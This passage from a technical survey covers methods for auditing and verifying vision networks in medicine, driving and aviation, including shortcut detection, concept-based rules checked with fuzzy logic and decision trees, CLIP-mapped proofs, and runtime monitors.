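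Pahde and colleagues found evidence that networks spread information about an artefact over several units. They used VGG16 and ResNet50 networks for skin, endoscopy and chest X-ray images, and ranked test images by how likely each was to contain an artefact such as a ruler or a pacemaker. A direction that combined all the units in a layer generally ranked the images better than the best single unit did. The direction would have had no advantage if one unit had carried all the information.

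*DDxBasis* (2026) describes a similar case. The experimenters drew a green dot on 90 per cent of the melanomas in a set of skin images and on 5 per cent of the other lesions. The resulting shortcut was spread across the model's representation. Their method gathered it into a single direction, and removing that direction removed the shortcut.

A green dot is an easy case because no lesion contains one. Red is harder because it is part of what a lesion looks like. Pahde and colleagues warn that colours which indicate disease may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone, in which case removing a direction can damage the diagnosis. In their endoscopy experiment, a ResNet50 was 83 per cent accurate on clean images when they removed the direction for a planted timestamp from every image, and 97 per cent accurate when they removed it only from images that seemed to contain the timestamp.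 Selective removal did not fully solve the problem for skin images. The network classified 87 per cent of clean photographs correctly, but only 60 per cent when every photograph had a black circle around it like the one a microscope leaves.

Adding red to the skin in the melanoma audit lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images, which means that the network mistook more of them for melanomas. This was unexpected because the red-skin unit supported "other", so the tint should have pushed more images into that class and left accuracy on non-melanoma images unchanged or higher. The tint must have had another effect that outweighed the one through the red-skin unit.

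One likely cause is that the tint covered the lesion as well as the skin around it. For example, the overlay changes a red value of 210 in the skin to 216 and a value of 80 in a dark mole to 125, so the difference between them shrinks from 130 to 91. The tint weakens every contrast in the photograph by 30 per cent. It also turns brown lesions reddish, and "red and black color" was one of the valid signs of melanoma. If this explanation is right, removing units that respond to red skin could not have prevented the errors, and part of the measured sensitivity is to the colour of the lesion, which the network is supposed to use. Tinting only the skin outside the lesion would separate the effect of skin colour from that of lesion colour.

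### How far the audit settles the requirements

The audit offers reasonable evidence that the classifier meets the presence requirement. Units matched signs of asymmetry, border and colour, although these matches rest on a vision-language model's similarity scores rather than dermatologists' outlines. A match for diameter or evolution would mean little.

The rule is also meant to guide the decision, but the evidence that it does is weaker. The relevance scores indicate that the blue-white veil unit contributed to melanoma scores, but nobody tested whether removing the veil from a photograph, or smoothing a ragged border, changed the diagnosis.

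The original and pruned networks clearly failed the exclusion requirement. The retrained network was much less sensitive to spurious features, but it cannot be judged to have passed or failed because no threshold was fixed in advance. The evidence is best for rulers and plasters, because the training artefacts were hand-made and the test artefacts came from real photographs. The tests with added artefacts did not cover hair, ink marks or vignetting, which were also on the list of spurious features. They also did not cover combinations, such as a ruler on red skin, although the same researchers' "ox" audit had shown that combinations can matter more than single features.

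Neither requirement covers accuracy. At 72.8 per cent on clean melanomas, the network still misses more than a quarter of them.

### Other medical audits

Pahde and colleagues audited a ResNet50 trained on the same skin photographs, but they did not use a list of forbidden concepts. They computed how relevant each unit was to each melanoma image and mapped the units so that those the network used in similar ways lay close together. They then looked at the example images of the groups that lay apart from the rest. One group responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint over the photograph.

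The bluish tint shows the advantage of this approach. The SemanticLens audit did not list it as spurious and counted "blue color" as a valid sign of melanoma, so a unit for tinted photographs could have passed as legitimate. But an artefact does not stand out if the network relies on it heavily. The planted timestamp in the endoscopy images was so dominant that it might not appear as an outlier. For chest X-rays with artificially raised brightness, the map of units did not clearly show the problem, but a map of the images did. A team could reasonably use both approaches, with a list to find known artefacts even when they dominate and a map to look for ones that nobody has listed.

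Audits can also raise false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG-16 on ISIC 2019 photographs that contained no planted microscope circles, then audited it with test images in which the circles mostly accompanied melanomas. The network could not have learned to rely on the circles, yet a linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be read from a layer, assigned them up to 12 per cent of the total importance. This share rose as the circles became more strongly associated with melanomas in the test images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) makes the same objection to an earlier auditing method based on correlations.

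ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the diagnosis and all the other concepts. Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 40 per cent of the variation, the circle alone 15 per cent, and both together 41 per cent. A method that considers each concept separately would attribute 15 per cent to the circle, but ICON would attribute only 1 per cent to it. In the experiment, ICON attributed less than 1 per cent to the circle in the last two layers of the clean network. In networks trained with circles on up to 90 per cent of the melanomas, the circle's share of the importance in the final score rose to 43 per cent.

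The clean network registered the circle in its early layers and filtered it out later, which an exclusion requirement allows. ICON also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. This figure can show that the list may be incomplete, but it doesn't identify what is missing. Because of how ICON divides the variation among concepts, it may attribute the effect of a weak shortcut to the diagnosis if the two are closely correlated, and the auditor may then miss the shortcut.

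Breast X-rays allow a comparison using different evidence, because radiologists have marked the abnormalities. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) examined Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on breast X-rays and their written reports, whose image network is convolutional. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on its last layer, then picked the ten features with the highest average activation in images with suspicious calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can indicate cancer. By his reading of the activation maps, seven of the ten responded strongly inside the marked areas. The maps seemed to fit less well for masses.

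However, his measurements showed poor agreement with the radiologists. He drew boxes around the most active areas and scored how well they matched the radiologists' boxes, from 0 to 1. The ten features for calcifications averaged 0.11 and those for masses 0.17. Calcifications can be tiny, so a feature may respond in the right place and still produce a box of the wrong size. Even so, the conflict between these scores and "seven out of ten" is a reason not to accept that figure as a measure of how well the network meets a requirement.

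Nakka also switched features off. Keeping only the top ten for each class nearly restored the model's original performance in several cases, and switching off more than the top ten caused a sharp drop. One prominent feature, number 15699, responded to the background, which Nakka took as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant features. However, this feature was active in images with and without calcifications, and a feature that adds roughly the same amount to every score does not help to tell the two apart. Nakka switched features off only in groups. Switching off number 15699 alone would show whether any diagnosis depends on it.

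## Checking rules about features in driving and aviation

The medical audits mostly examined one concept at a time, such as a ruler or a plaster. In driving and aviation, many requirements relate several concepts, as in Schwalbe's example that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. An engineer cannot confirm such a rule from pictures of single units, but can turn each concept into a *predicate*, a function that returns true or false, or a degree of truth, for an image or a position in it. A program can then check the rule on any number of images.

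The simplest predicate is a unit with a threshold. Suppose a unit matches the concept "leg" and the engineer counts any activation above 3 as a leg. The detector's output supplies a second predicate, "person". The rule "leg implies person" fails wherever the leg unit's activation exceeds 3 but the detector reports no person. Either the detector has missed a person, or the leg unit has responded to something else, such as a table leg. The engineer needs pictures of what activates the leg unit to judge which is more likely.

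### Limbs without a person

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tested the rule "Heads and limbs belong to a person" on two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Both were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. A detector that breaks this rule may overlook a pedestrian who is mostly hidden behind a parked car.

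Neither detector's output includes body parts, so Schwalbe and colleagues attached five small models, for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, to the detectors' inner layers and left the detectors unchanged. As in Net2Vec, each model combines a layer's channels into a number between 0 and 1 at every position. They calibrated the models so that a value of 0.8 should be right about 80 per cent of the time. For the "person" predicate, they assigned the detector's confidence to every position inside each box it had drawn around a person.

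Fuzzy logic can combine such numbers without first rounding them to true or false. One version, product logic, uses these formulas:

*a* or *b* = *a* + *b* − *a* · *b*

*a* implies *b* = 1 − *a* + *a* · *b*

Suppose that at one pixel the leg model gives 0.9, the arm model 0.2 and the other three 0, while the "person" predicate is only 0.1. The truth value of "body part" is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. The truth value of the rule is 1 − 0.92 + 0.92 · 0.1 = 0.17, so the rule is nearly false here, and the monitor's alarm value is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. Here is the same calculation for some other invented pixels:

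| Pixel | Body part | Person | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leg, person missed | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Clear leg, person found | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Doubtful leg, doubtful person | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Empty road | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

Ordinary logic with a threshold of 0.5 would treat the doubtful pixel as a complete violation. The empty road satisfies the rule because the rule applies only where there is a body part. Another fuzzy definition of "implies" divides *b* by *a*, which would give the empty road a truth value of only 0.25. In preliminary experiments, definitions of this kind caused many false alarms.

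The program scores a whole image by averaging the alarm values in every window of 33 by 33 pixels and taking the highest average. Each window is about as tall as a head in the test photographs. An image counted as faulty if, in some window, the detector had missed at least half the pixels that belonged to labelled people. The table shows results for calibrated models and product logic. The AUC compares the alarm values of faulty pixels or images with those of sound ones.

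| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the leg model with the labels | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Overlap of the wrist model with the labels | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| AUC for single pixels | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AUC for whole images | 0.63 | 0.70 |

For EfficientDet, the monitor could catch at least 98 per cent of the faulty images while at least 60 per cent of its alarms were justified. The published scores imply that about 60 per cent of the images were faulty, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have done about as well. The results at a stricter threshold are better evidence that the rule works, because at least 95 per cent of the alarms were justified, although the monitor caught only about a tenth of the faulty images.

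Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the alarm threshold was left at its default of 0.5, where it raised EfficientDet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to between 0.52 and 0.59. With the best threshold for each version, the scores were almost equal, at about 0.75.

Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, that every detected person should have a body part, to find false detections of people. For Mask R-CNN, the AUC was 0.93 but the best F1 score was 0.25. Only 1.6 per cent of the detections were false, so even a good ranking produced many false alarms.

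Inspecting individual images was more informative for validation. Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the photographs in which the first rule had the lowest truth values. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person whose visible parts were separated by an object, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. A team could turn each finding into a new requirement or additional training images.

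None of this proves how either detector will behave on new images. The program calculates each truth value exactly, but only the tests on COCO show how often a low value means the detector has missed someone. The result also depends on the body-part models, which overlapped only modestly with the labels. Because these models use the detector's own layers, a person those layers do not represent will not trigger an alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues add that the rules may contain human bias, such as assumptions about anatomy. The reverse rule, for instance, could cast doubt on a correct detection of someone whose limbs look unusual.

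### Extracting rules from activations

Feature-Guided Analysis, a method published in 2023, searches for the combination of neurons that indicates a feature. Its developers first applied it to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line on the ground. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the distance of the aircraft's nose from the line and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. An estimate is acceptable if it is within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the true values.

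The developers labelled 450 images by hand for features such as the centre line, shadows and skid marks. The labelling already exposed a gap in the data, because every image showed a cloudy day with good visibility. They used half of the images to extract rules and the other half to test them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the labelled images through the network and record the activations of its last three hidden layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons.
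2. For each feature, train a decision tree. At each branch, the tree asks whether one neuron's activation exceeds a certain value.
3. Keep only the end points of the tree where every image has the feature, or where none does.
4. Write the path to each end point as a rule.

A rule might be that the centre line is present if the value of neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and that of neuron 9 is at most 0.34. This rule is a predicate that sets a range for several neurons instead of a threshold for one.

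The developers also tested the method on YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object detector they trained on street scenes. They extracted the rules from 2,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) reprint the results for both networks, including those below, in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. Precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that also have the stated property, and recall is the share of images with that property that satisfy the rule.

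| Network | Rule for | Conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| TaxiNet | Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| TaxiNet | Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| TaxiNet | Aircraft on the centre line | 6 | 14% | 46% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian absent | 14 | 77% | 22% |

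The rule for pedestrians uses only 25 of the almost 800,000 neurons in its layer, so it is remarkable that it works at all. But it misses about two thirds of the images with pedestrians, which makes it far too weak to use as a predicate in a safety requirement.

The rules for TaxiNet are more useful. The developers applied both centre-line rules to 2,000 images. The rule for "present" matched 1,822, the rule for "absent" matched 79, and 99 matched neither. TaxiNet made poor estimates when the line was missing, so a monitor could reject such images before the aircraft acted on them. TaxiNet was also less accurate on images with shadows or dark skid marks, and from this the developers learned what kind of images to add to the training data.

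*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a related monitor for TaxiNet. In the case study, its rules predict unacceptable estimates directly, without naming a feature. The rules came from 5,554 images, and the monitor discarded 1,983 of the 11,108 images it ran on (18 per cent). Such a monitor needs no concept labels, but it does not show what is wrong with the images it rejects. An engineer could look through them for a common feature that the requirements should have mentioned.

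Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments because Boeing owns the TaxiNet data, the developers had not shared their version of YOLOv4-Tiny, and the program was not public. Formica and colleagues instead wrote their own program and tested it on handwritten digits and on microscope images of lymphomas, a group of blood cancers. Average precision was above 99 per cent on both. Average recall was 60 per cent for the digits and 46 per cent for the lymphomas.

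These tests were easier than finding pedestrians because most of the features were the networks' own classes, or groups of them, and layers near the output separate classes by design. For the lymphomas, a network had labelled the small image patches with more than 95 per cent confidence, so the rules were tested against its predictions rather than a doctor's labels. Recall also varied by up to 23 percentage points between versions of the same network trained on different parts of the data. A team should therefore extract and test the rules again whenever it retrains its network.

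Joining several rules with "or" raises recall. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, point out that each image reaches only one end point of the tree, so the recalls of the rules add up. In their example, one rule finds 2,900 of the 4,000 images with a feature and raises 31 false alarms, and another finds the remaining 1,100 and raises 221. Together, the two rules have 100 per cent recall and 94 per cent precision. Combining up to ten rules per feature raised average recall by 26 percentage points for the digits and 31 for the lymphomas, and lowered precision by less than one point. The researchers did not test the combinations on driving or runway images.

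By construction, every rule is perfectly accurate on the images it came from. This doesn't prove that the rule holds for other images, and with so few images the accuracy may be due to chance. The TaxiNet rule for "no skid marks" was based on five images and had a precision of zero in the test. Because a rule gives exact ranges for the neurons, a verification program could in principle prove that all activations within those ranges lead to an acceptable estimate. The developers left such proofs for future work. A proof would cover only the ranges, and the measured precision and recall would still be the only evidence linking them to shadows or centre lines.

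### Proving a rule through CLIP

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, did carry out proofs, using concepts from CLIP. Their specification language, Con-spec, can express rules such as

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

Whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than the concept "ears". Because the rule compares two concepts, nobody has to choose a threshold for either.

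The network was a ResNet18 that classified 96.7 per cent of its test images correctly. The images came from RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. The network's encoder turns an image into a list *w* of 512 numbers, and its last layer turns these into ten class scores. CLIP also represents an image as 512 numbers. Mangal and colleagues used the training images to learn a map from one list to the other:

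*z* = *Mw* + *d*

On test images, the map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's numbers. Each concept is represented by the average of CLIP's embeddings of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and its strength in an image is the cosine similarity between this average and *z*.

Mangal and colleagues then listed the comparisons that ought to hold. Trucks have 6 relevant attributes, including wheels, and 12 irrelevant ones, including ears. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons for trucks, and the total for all ten classes is 522. Most of the truck comparisons held for a large majority of the truck test images, except those involving the attribute "text". For the proofs, they kept only comparisons that held for more than 95 per cent of the training images.

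The proofs are feasible because the class scores and the concept strengths both depend on the image only through *w*. A program can therefore search the possible values of *w* for a counterexample, without analysing the encoder's millions of weights. A counterexample is a point where the network predicts "truck" although ears are at least as strong as wheels. If none exists, the rule holds for every point in the region searched. The length of *z* cancels out of the comparison, so all the conditions are linear and each search took only seconds.

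In an invented example with two numbers, *w*₁ lies between 1 and 4, *w*₂ lies between 0 and 3, and the network predicts "truck" when *w*₁ is at least as large as *w*₂. After the map, the strength of wheels minus that of ears is 2*w*₁ − *w*₂. This equals *w*₁ + (*w*₁ − *w*₂), which is at least 1 whenever the network predicts "truck". The rule therefore holds at infinitely many points, including ones that no test image has reached. If the difference were *w*₁ − 2*w*₂ instead, the point (3, 2) would be a counterexample.

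Choosing the region is the difficult part. Mangal and colleagues first let each of the 512 numbers take any value in its range among images classified as trucks. This region contains many combinations that no photograph produces. For example, if one truck has the numbers (1, 3) and another has (3, 1), the region also includes (3, 3). The search found violations, and Mangal and colleagues attribute many of them to these meaningless combinations. Smaller regions, based on groups of images that activate similar neurons, had weaker violations. Two of the eleven small regions for trucks had no violations, but each contained only one point, so the proof established no more than a test on one image would have.

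A successful search proves that one direction in CLIP's space outweighs another throughout the region. The fit of the map and the success rates of the comparisons were measured on RIVAL-10. The interpretation depends on whether CLIP's direction for "wheels" represents wheels and whether the map preserves what the ResNet represents. The proof also does not show that the network relies on wheels, since another feature that usually accompanies them could raise the truck score.

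CLIP correctly classified one photograph of an aeroplane, but the ResNet classified it as a ship. When Mangal and colleagues used the map to convert the ResNet's representation of the photograph into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also gave "ship". They take this as evidence that the two models' representation spaces do not match exactly. The result is encouraging for an auditor, because the map preserved the ResNet's mistake.

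Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used this effect to locate faults in the same kind of network. They took images that the ResNet misclassified but CLIP recognised, and gave the mapped numbers to CLIP's classifier. If it was also wrong, they attributed the error to the encoder, and otherwise to the last layer. About 40 per cent of ordinary errors were attributed to the encoder and 60 per cent to the last layer. For adversarial images, the encoder's share was 90 per cent. The diagnosis assumes that the map is accurate, since an error in the map would look like an error in the encoder.

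They also built a monitor that evaluates all 18 × 18 = 324 comparisons for each new image, then checks whether the pattern looks more like that of correctly or incorrectly classified images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, but most of its alarms could be false in routine use. A network with an accuracy of 96.7 per cent makes 330 errors in 10,000 images. If the monitor is 80 per cent accurate for both errors and correct answers, it will catch 264 of the errors but also raise 1,934 false alarms.

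### Rules about sequences of images

SemaLens, which Mavridou and colleagues proposed in 2025, would apply the same ideas to video. It has four modules:

| Module | Intended use |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Check a requirement on a sequence of images, during operation or afterwards |
| Img Generate | Generate varied test images and videos from a written requirement |
| Test | Measure which features a set of test images covers |
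| AED (analyse, explain, debug) | Examine a network's concepts through a map into CLIP's space |

The demonstration uses the rover requirement from REACT that whenever the rover is on the path, it must eventually reach the traffic cone. CLIP compares each camera image with captions for "on path" and "cone encounter", and a predicate counts as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. In the example sequence, the requirement is satisfied from the third image onwards. While the rover is still moving, a monitor cannot declare the requirement violated, because the cone may still appear. Adding a deadline, such as "within 200 images", would solve this.

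The Test module might have revealed the gap in the TaxiNet data without manual labelling. It would count an image as covering "fog" if the similarity CLIP measured between the image and that word exceeded a threshold, and the low count would have alerted the team.

Mavridou and colleagues report no error rates for SemaLens, and they acknowledge that vision-language models still handle complex spatial relationships poorly. In the rover example, CLIP processes the camera images directly, so the monitor checks whether CLIP detects a cone, not whether the rover's own network does. Checking the rover's network would require a map like the one in the Con-spec study, and any errors in that map would affect the monitor's results.

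Choosing a threshold such as 0.4 is another weak point. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to set it from data. The engineer defines a concept with reference images instead of words, and the predicate is true if the current image's embedding is close enough to the embedding of at least one reference image. Conformal prediction then uses separate calibration examples to choose the maximum distance, with a statistical guarantee of reliability.

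In one example, a robot arm must not grasp an object. The reference images show the object before the robot grasps it, and the largest permitted distance is 0.409. Over four successive images, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the rule fails at the fourth image, in which the robot has grasped the object. The shrinking margin could also serve as an early warning.

Kapoor and colleagues found strong agreement between such monitors and the true states in several robot manipulation tasks. However, the statistical guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so a predicate calibrated on images from clear days has no guarantee in fog. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that closeness in the embedding space may not match the distinction the rule requires.

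### Checking that a predicate deserves its name

Heat maps can show whether "pedestrian" in a rule corresponds to pedestrians in the image. Feature-Guided Analysis used them to highlight the pixels that most affected the neurons in each rule. The maps for "centre line present", shadows and skid marks highlighted the correct features. When the centre line was missing, the map did not make clear what TaxiNet was using instead.

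Pictures of a rule's mistakes are often more informative than pictures of its successes. The YOLOv4-Tiny rule for pedestrians is wrong for 30 per cent of the images that satisfy it. If most of those images show empty zebra crossings, the predicate partly means "crossing", and any requirement that uses it will be wrong in the same way. For the body-part rule, the shape of an alarm can help to show whether the detector has missed someone. The body-part models have low resolution, so the areas they mark may extend past the edge of a person the detector has found. A thin alarm around the edge of a detected person is therefore probably harmless, whereas one that covers a whole leg is more likely to indicate a miss.

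Mangal and colleagues validated their concepts statistically, but an engineer could also visualise them. If *q* is CLIP's direction for "wheels", then

*q* · *z* = (*M*ᵀ*q*) · *w* + *q* · *d*

where *M*ᵀ is the matrix *M* with its rows and columns swapped. The list *M*ᵀ*q* contains one weight for each of the 512 channels in the ResNet's last convolutional layer, so the engineer can visualise it like any other direction. If the pictures show mainly asphalt, the proof is still valid, but it concerns asphalt rather than wheels. Photographs of trucks on grass and of empty roads would show which of the two the direction responds to.
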